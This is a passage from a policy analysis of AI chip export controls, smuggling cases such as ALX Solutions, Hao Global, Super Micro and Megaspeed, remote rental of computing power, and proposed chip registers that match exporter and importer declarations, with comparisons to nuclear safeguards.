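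- **Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil:** the exporter now needs a licence here too, unless the recipient or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States. In that case the exporter must send BIS a report.
- **The United Arab Emirates:** the exporter needs a licence unless the sale involves only companies that the US government has approved in advance.
- **Any country:** the exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or an embargoed country.

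The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the destination. One exception would have let a company in a middle-tier country receive up to 1,700 chips a year without a licence. Burga warned in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that smugglers could use this allowance by setting up a shell company for a few thousand dollars. Ten shell companies could have received 17,000 chips a year without anyone filing a false export report.

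Controls also apply before a chip reaches a server. A separate BIS rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), told foundries and packaging companies how to check their orders. The November 2026 rule requires them to get a licence before transferring certain advanced chips for a designer that the US government has neither approved nor authorised. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order its own chips through a front company.

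China can legally receive one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200. In January 2026 BIS stopped refusing such sales by default and began judging each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, Chinese buyers must follow screening procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Chips that enter the United States on their way to China also face a 25% tariff.

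This detour produces more records than a direct sale. An H200 leaves Taiwan, enters and leaves the United States, and then enters China. A laboratory also handles it along the way. If the laboratory recorded serial numbers, investigators would have a list from someone other than the buyer or seller. But none of the published conditions requires Chinese customs to confirm to the US government that the chips arrived.

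Figures for the legal trade are already hard to reconcile. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. At about $25,000 each, the price Burga gives for a similar chip, that would be about 96,000 chips. Yet Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Both figures could be right if Nvidia booked many of the sales in other quarters or had not yet counted them as revenue.

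The stock in Hong Kong could also cause an innocent mismatch between export and import records. American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip stored there has reached its declared destination. Mainland customs would have no record of it, because Beijing has withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but gave no reason.

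Congress may soon add to these rules. In early December, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported that the leaders of both chambers and the relevant committee had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would require exporters to be able to check where their chips are. Congress still had to pass the defence bill before the act could become law.

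### Permits in Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for the export, transit and transshipment of powerful AI chips of American origin. Companies must also notify the government 30 days in advance. These rules apply when chips leave or pass through the country, so they don't give the government a list of the chips that entered and were supposed to stay.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that some companies had rented space in data centres, imported AI chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). In such a case, the declarations for the export to Malaysia and the Malaysian import would match, so comparing them would not reveal the re-export. Another minister told Bloomberg that Malaysia had not approved the shipments in question,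 according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

Malaysia's government plans to make data centres disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the requirement will cover only chips under US export controls, and that ministers expect to put the bill to parliament in 2027. Johari has also said that American authorities can ask his government to confirm information. If the US had licensed 2,400 chips for a site and the operator declared 2,000, officials would have a 400-chip gap to investigate.

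But a yearly or one-off total would hide swaps. An operator could re-export 400 chips and replace them with 400 older ones that are also controlled. Johari has not said whether operators must declare models and serial numbers. Electricity use is a poor substitute because it depends on cooling and workload as well as the number of chips.

Singapore requires a declaration for exports and a special permit for goods on its own strategic list. That list has followed international control agreements, which don't include all the American limits on AI chips. So when Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million that had gone on to Malaysia, it accused them of defrauding the suppliers by lying about who would use the machines.

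Taiwan requires permits to export strategic high-tech commodities, and in June 2025 it added the Chinese chip companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. Taiwan and Singapore can each issue an import certificate before a sale and a delivery verification afterwards if the exporting government requests them, much like the narcotics documents of 1925. An exporting government that requested both for every large sale of AI servers would get a form of two-sided reporting without a new treaty, but it would need staff to read the replies.

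### Three prosecutions

Court cases show the lies smugglers have told, but only in schemes that investigators discovered. In each case below, suppose that sellers had reported the serial numbers of exported chips and that the named importer had to report the same numbers within 30 days of delivery.

In August 2025 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small California company. According to the complaint, they sent Nvidia chips to China between October 2022 and July 2025. Export records showed more than 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but the payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China. A 2023 invoice for more than $28 million named a customer in Singapore, but a US export control officer there could not confirm that the goods had arrived or find the company at its address.

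An importer's report would probably have exposed that sale within two or three months, because the named importer didn't exist and couldn't have filed one. The officer in effect did the matching by hand. However, if the smugglers had named one of the freight companies as the importer, that company could have truthfully reported the serial numbers and then sent the chips to China. Its report would have matched the exporter's, and only a check on the re-export could have revealed the diversion.

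In October 2025, the owner of Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty to smuggling. The Justice Department said he and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using papers that misstated the goods and their destinations. Investigators traced more than $50 million in payments from China.

Prosecutors said that in a related scheme, buyers told sellers the chips were for customers in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and the export papers described the cargo as ordinary computer parts.

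If the buyers had named a customer in Thailand, the lack of an import report from Thailand could have exposed the lie within a few months. But nobody would have expected an import report for chips that were supposedly staying in the United States, so a missing one would not have looked suspicious. The false export declaration would not have revealed the diversion either, because it didn't mention AI chips. To detect it, investigators would have needed a record of who owned each chip after its first sale.

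In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro. The prosecutors alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers since 2024 while hiding that many were for customers in China. According to the indictment, servers worth at least $510 million went on to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025, after workers repacked them in unmarked boxes.

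Prosecutors allege that the accused prepared for inspections by filling warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, and that cameras recorded people using a hair dryer to loosen labels in order to move them from one machine to another. The prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

Reports by serial number would not have exposed this scheme on delivery, because the Southeast Asian company did receive the servers. The reports could have helped the scheme by giving the company's purchases records with no discrepancies. An inspector who later compared the machines' labels with the reported serial numbers might also have found that every number matched. Switching on the machines and reading the numbers stored in the chips would have been a much stronger test, since a dummy server has no working chips.

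### The Megaspeed investigation

US authorities suspect Megaspeed of a similar scheme but have not shown that diversion took place. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the legal basis was a "significant risk" of diversion, and notes that the department did not claim in the rule that any had occurred. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

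The listing came more than two years after the earliest date the investigation could have opened, and about 17 months after Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained about the delay and questioned whether Nvidia had known its customer. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Singaporean and American investigations were still running in late November.

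The US rule places three of the seven companies in Malaysia, but the Malaysian government says that only two are Malaysian. The third is PT Megaspeed International, and "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian limited company. If an exporter and an importer reported different countries for the same buyer, software could fail to match their records of a legitimate sale.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

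Published estimates of chip smuggling cover a wide range because nobody can count chips that both exporter and importer hide. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They inferred these figures from reported deals and other signs of the black market, so the range matters more than the median.

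The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in the previous three months, citing sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade. At $25,000 each, that would be 40,000 chips, or 160,000 a year at the same rate. Many were newer and more expensive, so the true number was probably lower. The two estimates are compatible, but they cover different years and may rely on some of the same rumours and sellers.

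The court cases give a firmer lower limit. The $160 million in the Texas case would buy about 6,400 chips at the same price, although some of that sum was for attempted exports. The alleged $510 million of diverted servers would contain fewer than 20,400 chips, because the price of a server includes other parts. If the New York allegations are true, these two cases would account for a meaningful share of the median estimate.

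After the guilty plea in Texas in October 2025, Nvidia can no longer credibly claim, as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, did that May, that there is no evidence of any AI chip diversion. Its better argument, made to the Financial Times, is that smuggled chips are a poor basis for a data centre because the company supports only authorised products. The lack of support might discourage buyers who need repairs and software help, but it doesn't make the chips useless.

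### Using chips without moving them

A Chinese company can use AI chips abroad without importing them. It rents computing power from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia, sends its data over the internet and downloads the results, which can include a trained AI model. The chips are shipped only once, to Malaysia, and both sides report that shipment truthfully.

For several years many lawyers regarded renting computing power to Chinese customers as legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but didn't expressly mention rented computing. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)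 argues that this encouraged companies to build data centres in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers.

BIS now says that the 2023 wording already covered some of these arrangements, including those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the agency's claims about past deals are open to dispute. The Financial Times has reported that Nvidia told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business.

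The November rule sets a separate threshold for future exports, measured in total processing performance. This is a score based on how fast chips calculate and the precision of the numbers they handle. A data centre crosses the threshold if it provides more than 12 million points to companies headquartered in China, Macau or an embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

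The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting one system across several sites. But ten unconnected centres could each rent 700 chips to one customer. The customer would find it hard to train one large model on all 7,000, but could use them for many smaller jobs or to run finished models.

The licence requirement also applies if a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. Centres that already exceeded the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or face possible limits on future supplies. BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, as long as someone files a report.

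To enforce this, BIS relies heavily on information from the data centres. Exporters must find out how a centre checks its customers and whether Chinese companies own or control any of those customers. If the centre refuses to say, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. But if the centre gave the exporter a false customer list, BIS would have no separate report from the customers to check it against.

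Many data centre operators may not know who ultimately uses the servers they house. Some rent out only space and power and can see little of what lies beyond that, according to the analyst Royce Tan, cited in The Jakarta Post. A tenant in Malaysia may sell computing time to a reseller in Singapore, which sells it to a company in China, so the building's owner could count every server correctly and still not know the final user.

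Remote use also makes evidence of smuggling harder to interpret. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in published Chinese AI models suggesting they were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. Such patterns may identify the type of chip, but not where it was used. The developers could have used smuggled chips in China, or they could have rented the same type in Malaysia, in which case the trade records would show nothing wrong.

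## How matched declarations could work for AI chips

Matching an export of AI chips with an import requires telling one chip from another, and customs records don't make this possible. A chip register would solve this by recording each chip's serial number, owner and location. Researchers have published several designs since 2023, but most require a report from only one side of a sale.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

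The procedure below combines parts of those designs and adds a separate report from each side. An international agency could run the register, or one government's export control office could start it alone.

1. **Manufacture:** The chip maker enters each chip's model and serial number before the chip leaves the factory. The server maker adds the server's serial number and lists the chips inside.
2. **Notice:** At least 14 days before shipping, the seller declares the serial numbers, the buyer, the site where the servers will run and the expected arrival date.
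3. **Dispatch:** The seller confirms within two days that the servers have left.
4. **Receipt:** Within 30 days of delivery, the buyer reports the serial numbers, the seller, the site and the date directly to the register. The buyer's staff read the numbers from the machines and can't see the seller's list.
5. **Matching:** Software searches the receipts for each serial number. The two reports match if they give the same chip, server, seller, buyer and site, and the arrival date is later than the dispatch date.
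6. **Reconciliation:** If no receipt has come 30 days after the expected arrival, the register's staff question both sides. The seller answers for the chips until the reports match.

The 14 days' notice comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is a research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. The rule on responsibility resembles one in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Belfield would hold the last recorded holder of a diverted chip responsible, which gives each company in the chain a reason to check its customer.

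The seller can still email the list of serial numbers to the buyer, who can copy it into the receipt without opening a box. The receipt would then be no more independent than a nuclear plant's report that repeats the shipper's weight. To prevent this, the register could require proof that only the delivered chip can produce, such as a reply signed with a secret key stored inside it.

After delivery, the same pair of reports would cover every later change of hands:

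| Event | First report | Second report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resale or a move to another site | The old holder or site | The new holder or site, even in the same country |
| Repair | The data centre that removes the chip | The repair firm that receives it, which then reports any replacement as a new shipment |
| Scrapping | The holder | The plant that destroys the chip, with an inspector's certificate |

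Domestic sales need both sides' reports because smugglers can claim that chips will stay in the country, as the buyers in the Texas case sometimes did. Repairs could produce more paperwork than sales. If owners sent 3% of ten million chips for repair each year and got each one back, the register would receive reports of 600,000 journeys. That is more than the roughly 500,000 transfers of nuclear material the IAEA handles each year, but software could match most of the chip reports without human help.

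Holders could easily hide a diversion as scrapping if they only had to declare that a chip had stopped working. Scher and colleagues would therefore treat a broken chip as a working one until officials certified its destruction, and would ban the sale of its parts without permission. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that owners could instead keep old chips in monitored storage until they were obsolete, by which time a smuggler would gain little by falsely claiming to have destroyed them.

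### Counting chips and weighing uranium

Chips are easier to match than uranium because each one stays identifiable. Plants can mix batches of uranium powder, but a server keeps its serial number even if a distributor divides the delivery among ten customers. Servers can also be counted exactly, so matching them doesn't require an allowance for measurement error.

A unique serial number also makes clerical mistakes less serious. If someone entered the wrong country code, as in the earlier nuclear example, software could search every country's receipts for the servers' serial numbers, find them in the right country's receipts and flag the error. This software should match a far larger share of transfers than the IAEA's, which matches a quarter of foreign nuclear transfers, but none of the proposals reports a trial that measured the rate.

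Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. A register that began with those companies would list nearly all new chips from the suppliers that took part.

However, a serial number on a label is weaker evidence than a property of the material. An inspector who doubts a uranium shipment can sample it, and relabelling the shipment won't change the result. Enrichment also releases particles that inspectors can detect some distance away. Baker found no obvious equivalent for AI, so chips that reach a hidden data centre leave fewer physical traces.

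It is also harder to say how many missing chips matter, because there is no equivalent of the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. Scher and colleagues would require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep their chips in a declared facility. They calculated that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most their proposed treaty would allow for training a model.

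At the same speed, 2,000 chips would need about six days, but they would need about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ operations, which Belfield described in 2024 as the usual threshold for extra government scrutiny. Losing 2,000 chips could therefore be a grave breach of a strict treaty but a minor breach of a looser rule.

Chips also lose value faster than uranium or plutonium. Plutonium stolen 20 years ago could still go into a bomb, but a company that wants to build leading AI models has to keep buying new chips. A smuggler therefore gains most in the first few years after a diversion, so a register that took 15 months to reveal it, as the chemical declarations can, would be of limited use.

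### An order with 250 servers missing

Suppose an American company sells a buyer in Malaysia 12,500 servers with eight chips each, or 100,000 chips in total. At $300,000 a server, the order is worth $3.75 billion. The buyer secretly sends 250 of the servers, which contain 2,000 chips and are worth $75 million, to another country.

If the buyer leaves those servers out of its report, the software matches 12,250 and lists the other 250 by number. A comparison of totals would show the same shortfall but not which machines were missing. With the numbers, the register's staff can check whether all 250 were on one delayed flight, which would suggest a false alarm. They can also ask repair firms and other data centres to watch for the 2,000 chips.

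If the buyer instead claims to have received all 12,500, the reports match and the comparison reveals nothing. Someone has to go and look. Inspectors choose 150 servers at random from the buyer's own declaration and ask to see them. Each choice has a 98% chance of landing on a server that is really there, so the chance that they miss the diversion is:

0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.048, or about 5%

The true figure is slightly lower, at 4.7%, because the inspectors don't pick the same server twice. If each check takes ten minutes, the whole sample takes 25 working hours.

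Smaller diversions are much harder to find. This table shows how many of the 12,500 servers inspectors must check to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing:

| Servers missing | Chips missing | Servers to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,250 | 10,000 | 29 |
| 250 | 2,000 | 148 |
| 25 | 200 | about 1,410 |
| 2 | 16 | about 9,700 |

A random sample of 150 servers has about a 95% chance of revealing a 2% loss, however large the stock is. In a country with 1.25 million servers, though, a 2% loss is 25,000 servers, and the same sample would have only about a 3% chance of revealing that 250 were missing. To find one modest diversion, inspectors therefore do better to sample each large order separately than to sample at random across the whole country.

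The calculation also assumes that inspectors always recognize a missing server when they check for it. If dummy servers and switched labels, like those alleged in the New York case, fooled them half the time, each check would have only a 1% chance of exposing the diversion, and the chance that all the checks miss it would rise to 22%. Inspectors therefore need to read the numbers stored in the chips.

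The buyer must not be able to prepare for the sample either. If inspectors visit its ten sites one after another, it can move servers ahead of them. Baker suggests short-notice visits, with inspectors posted at the exits to check what leaves. He would also require sites to hold chips for a minimum period, because otherwise an operator could claim to have just shipped out any chips the inspectors asked to see.

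Such visits could greatly reduce the expected gain from a false receipt. In the earlier example of a bribed importer, inspectors had to catch more than about 13% of false receipts to make the scheme unprofitable. If each visit had a 95% chance of detecting a false receipt, they would need to visit about one buyer in seven, assuming penalties were as large relative to the gain as in that example.

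### Checking where a chip is

A cheaper way to check on chips after delivery is to send them a message and time the reply. The method works like this:

1. A trusted computer, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
3. The landmark confirms the signature and measures how long the exchange took.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

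Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,500 km away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. Moving a chip from Europe to China would add tens of milliseconds, which is much easier to measure than the few microseconds Belfield gives.

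A cheat can't make a chip's reply arrive sooner than the distance allows, so the chip can't appear nearer to the landmark than it is. Delaying the reply would only make the chip appear farther away, which has no benefit. Slow networks can produce false alarms, so the landmark would repeat the test and use the fastest reply. The method is also imprecise. For example, a 500 km circle around Kuala Lumpur includes Singapore and part of Indonesia.

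The test depends on the key staying inside the chip. If someone copied it onto another device in Malaysia, that device could answer while the chip ran in China. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that H100s have a private key protected by hardware, but that there are serious doubts about how secure such keys are. Scher and colleagues warn that an owner could also refuse to install the necessary software.

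*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) compares this test with other ways to check a chip's location that the United States could introduce within about a year. The timing test costs relatively little, but it reveals little until the chips are switched on, so it is of limited use while they are in transit or in a warehouse. Video tours avoid the expense of travel, but the operator could stage them or fake the footage with AI. In-person visits are harder to fool but need many staff, so Avellar would reserve them for risky exports. The timing test could come first, followed by a video check or a visit if the result looked wrong.

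Matched declarations fill the gap before installation, since a shipment that disappears from a warehouse never gets a truthful receipt. The three methods would work differently in these cases:

| What happens to the servers | Matched declarations | Random inspection | Timing test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They disappear on the way, and the buyer reports nothing | Reveal it once the receipt is overdue | Can't find them without knowing where to look | Can't reach chips that are switched off |
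| The buyer confirms them falsely | Show a match | Likely to reveal a large loss | Reveals it if the chips reply late or not at all |
| The buyer receives them and secretly exports them later | Still show the old match | Likely to reveal a large loss | Reveals it if the chips reply late or not at all |
| The buyer keeps them and rents them to a forbidden customer | Show a match | Finds them all present | Finds them where they should be |

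Few officials are available for any of this work. Avellar found in July 2026 that BIS had a small budget and outdated technology, and that even the $450 million requested for its 2027 financial year would not make up the shortfall. One option is to accredit private auditors, whom exporters would pay to inspect their customers. The United States has no such system yet, and an auditor who depends on an exporter for business may be slow to report that exporter's best customer.

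### What the proposals ask of each side

The proposals differ in what they require largely because they have different aims. Avellar wants to enforce American export controls. Belfield wants to supply advanced chips only to countries that regulate powerful AI systems, under what he calls a Secure Chips Agreement. Scher and colleagues want to stop large-scale AI training almost everywhere.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed whether each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme could work for AI. In one of them, a nuclear plant submits an itemised list of its material. The AI equivalent would be a confidential list of the hardware in a data centre, including the chips. Krawec rated this hardly feasible for now because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

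| Proposal | What the exporting side does | What the importing side does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baker, 2023 | Its government lists its chips and their locations for an international body, and updates the list when they leave. | Its government adds them to its own list and lets inspectors check a random sample. |
| Belfield, 2024 | Chip makers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a registry. | It reports if it resells the chips, and auditors may visit. |
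| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Its government may have to accept controls on the supply chain, to show that it sent the right number of untampered chips. | Its government shows that nobody resells the chips or passes them on without approval. |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Its government gives 14 days' notice, waits for approval, and agrees the route, custody and receipt with a central body. | Its government does the same for route, custody and receipt, then includes the chips in a register that it updates every 90 days. |
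| Krawec, 2026 | No report of the sale. | The data centre's operator or the AI developer lists its hardware for a central body. |
| Avellar, 2026 | The exporter checks the buyer before the sale and may check the chips' location afterwards. | It answers the exporter's questions and cooperates with location checks. |

Only Scher and colleagues explicitly involve both governments in documenting each international transfer, but their text doesn't require two independent reports. If the governments agreed on their account before sending it, the central body would receive something like the joint form that some states once sent to the IAEA, and would have little chance of catching a disagreement. But inspectors could watch the transfer, which would provide evidence independent of both governments.

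Baker's scheme could produce a similar comparison without transfer reports. If a chip left one country's list and didn't appear on another's, it would count as missing. Governments would have to update their lists often, though, because a chip in transit would be on neither list or on both. Baker presents the scheme as a test of whether nuclear methods could be adapted, and explicitly not as a policy recommendation.

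Belfield says a registry could start with only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. When Nvidia sold chips to Microsoft, the registry could receive a report from each side. But if Nvidia's chips went to a server maker and then to a small distributor, neither buyer would be among the six. The known smuggling cases involved such intermediaries, so this minimum registry would lack reports from both sides for the kind of sales most in need of checking.

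Krawec also considered voluntary reports, which she thought more feasible. She suggested that AI companies publish more about their models and safety tests, whereas the IAEA's voluntary scheme covers trade. In a closer equivalent to that scheme, chip makers and large buyers would separately report their deliveries to a neutral body. Rivals can start such an arrangement without a treaty, as they did with the letters of 1974, but it may leave many gaps, as it did during the long wait for France and China.

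### Who would gain from reporting

Chip makers already keep serial numbers, but they have little reason to track chips after the sale because they get paid even if someone later smuggles them. A register would appeal more to chip makers if it replaced broader restrictions. For example, Nvidia would probably prefer to report serial numbers if that let honest customers in Malaysia and Singapore buy without an American licence.

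Distributors have more to lose, since they may not want Nvidia to learn who their customers are and sell to them directly. Belfield's rule would make a distributor responsible for every chip until the next holder took it over, giving the distributor a strong reason to demand a receipt from the customer. But the rule can't deter a front company with nothing to lose. A refundable deposit might work better. If the register held $30,000 for each $300,000 server until the reports matched, the distributor in the example would have $7.5 million at stake on the 250 missing servers before any court case began.

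Countries such as Malaysia and Singapore earn money from data centres and from trade in the machines used in them. Confirming deliveries would help these countries keep their supply of chips, especially if the alternative were a ban on sales to the whole country. Belfield also expects countries that regulate AI to cut off any state that offers a refuge from their rules. But a government that profits from smuggling can falsely confirm deliveries. Letting importers report directly to the register would make this harder, though the government could still pressure its companies.

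The United States wants to know where exported chips go, but it may be less willing to disclose where its own are. Its armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI, and an exact list of sites would be useful to an enemy. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state could take public responsibility for a chip without revealing the chip's exact location, and prove its claims by other means, such as short-notice inspections. That compromise would protect military sites but make it harder to check where the chips were.

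China has the least reason to take part under current rules. It gains from chips that arrive in breach of American law, so its customs service has no motive to report them to the United States. Legal sales of the H200 would be an easier place to start, because the United States could make further supplies conditional on confirmation of receipt. But China has held back large-scale imports of that chip, so the prospect of more may not persuade it.

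A treaty that also restricted the United States would give China a different motive. Each country would want to know that the other had no hidden chips, and Scher and colleagues think that neither would trust the other's voluntary declarations. In their draft, the two countries initially govern the agreement together, and each uses its own inspectors and intelligence services to check the other's compliance. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government yet has the political will for this.

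Taiwan would be a further difficulty, because many export reports would have to come from there and Beijing doesn't accept it as a state that can sign treaties. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in Taiwan's agreement with the IAEA and the United States, which lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear plants even though Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan could report chip exports under a similar arrangement.

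### Collusion and forged numbers

Collusion defeats matching completely, as the example of 250 falsely confirmed servers shows. Defenders of a register can reply that collusion becomes harder to maintain over time, but this depends on someone continuing to check the chips. The buyer would then have to keep up the lie at every inspection and timing test, and couldn't send the missing chips to an authorised repair firm without explaining where they had been.

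An invented serial number will fail the first test because it won't be on the manufacturer's list. A smuggler can get past this test by sending a genuine chip to a hidden site and putting its serial number on a dummy at the declared site. Software would flag the duplicate number if both chips appeared in the register, but the hidden chip will never be entered there.

A signed reply from the chip would expose a dummy unless the smuggler had copied the chip's key. For registers that rely on occasional inspections, Harack and colleagues describe a simple alternative, a seal made of glitter glue. The glitter settles in a random pattern, which an inspector photographs. The pattern would be very hard to reproduce, and the seal very hard to move intact, so a later inspector could check for tampering by comparing the seal with the photograph. The seal would have to cover the joint between the chip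 and its board. A seal on the outside of a server could stay intact while someone removed the chips through another panel.

Neither method helps if smugglers relabel the chips before export, as in the Texas case. A register would still show the last declared owner in the United States, and an inspector who visited that owner would not find the chips there.

### Trade secrets

A full register would be valuable to a spy because it would show how much computing power each AI company had, where it was and when the next delivery was due. It would also show which distributors served which customers.

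Confidentiality rules would offer some protection, as they do for nuclear accounts, but cryptography could reduce how much data the register holds. Harack and colleagues describe cryptographic commitments, which use a formula called a hash function to turn data into a short code. The same data always produce the same code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the data. The owner can submit codes for a large set of records and later reveal the few records that an inspector picks at random.

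The buyer and seller could each use the same formula to turn chips' serial numbers into codes and submit only the codes, which software would match. Serial numbers follow patterns, so a spy could try every likely number until one gave the right code. To prevent this, the seller would have to send the buyer a long random key, which both would combine with each number before applying the formula. But the register's staff then couldn't look up a stolen chip by its number unless one of the companies gave them the key.

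Inspections of data centres should reveal fewer secrets than companies may fear. Harack and colleagues argue that a person walking through one sees the layout, machines and cables, which are mostly what the inspector needs to check. They are less hopeful about chip factories, where TSMC and Nvidia guard methods that keep them ahead of competitors. A register can avoid most of this problem by tracking chips only once they are finished and leave the factory. But it then relies on the manufacturer's own count, unless inspectors also watch the exits or install meters on the production machines, as Baker suggests.

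### Chips sold before the register and chips made outside it

A register that covered only new sales would leave out the chips that companies and smugglers already have. Belfield replies that these chips soon become outdated, so a country that can't buy new ones will fall behind. Scher and colleagues reject this argument for their purposes, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the world's total.

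They disagree partly because they want to prevent different things. Old chips matter less each year if the aim is to slow a rival, but they can remain dangerous if the aim is to prevent anyone from training a model above a certain ability, because better methods reduce the computing power needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a task that takes 2,000 chips now would take about 220 in two years.

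Investigators could use manufacturers' sales records to look for chips already in circulation. Suppose the records list five million chips and owners declare 4.7 million. The other 300,000 would include broken chips, chips that careless owners failed to declare, and smuggled chips, whose owners would stay silent because a truthful declaration would incriminate them. Investigators could start with the last known buyer of each undeclared chip.

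Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to find and list every group of chips above the 16-chip limit. They think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect difficulty with sites below 100. The 2,000 diverted chips in the example would fall in the uncertain range. The deadline looks optimistic for small sites, since American investigators spent far longer on a single company, Megaspeed.

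New chips can also come from factories that don't report. Comparing exports and imports can't reveal chips that a country makes and uses at home, just as it couldn't have revealed the uranium Iraq produced itself. Belfield wrote in 2024 that independent supply chains were years if not decades away. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that China's emerging industry already made some notable AI chips. They propose monitoring production from the manufacture of the main processor and its memory onwards, and halting it at any plant that inspectors can't monitor. China would have to agree to that, so a register run by the United States and its allies would leave out Chinese production.

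### Remote use

Renting computing power abroad is the hardest problem to solve with a better register, because no chip moves. Officials could still use the register to see where large numbers of chips were and which operators to question about their customers.

Governments could also require matched declarations for rented computing time. The data centre would report each large customer, and the customer would separately report the computing time it bought. If a data centre left out a reseller, the reseller's honest report could expose the omission. But a Chinese company trying to avoid American rules would not file a report with an American agency, so this would work mainly among countries that had joined the same agreement.

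Scher and colleagues would also check what the chips are doing. Their draft allows for inspectors and cameras in data centres, measurements of electricity use, and reruns of declared work to see whether the results match. These measures are far more intrusive than a list of serial numbers. Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states couldn't yet verify compliance with rules on data centre computing, but might be able to after about five years of serious effort.

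### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

Krawec argues that individual IAEA tools can be useful for AI even if the institution as a whole is a poor model. She is responding to critics who have often called an "IAEA for AI" unworkable, usually citing broad differences in the technology, in enforcement and in the role of governments. Her argument is strong for matched declarations because governments have also used them outside the nuclear field, for morphine and industrial chemicals. The method needs goods that both sides can identify and a third party that can question both sides.

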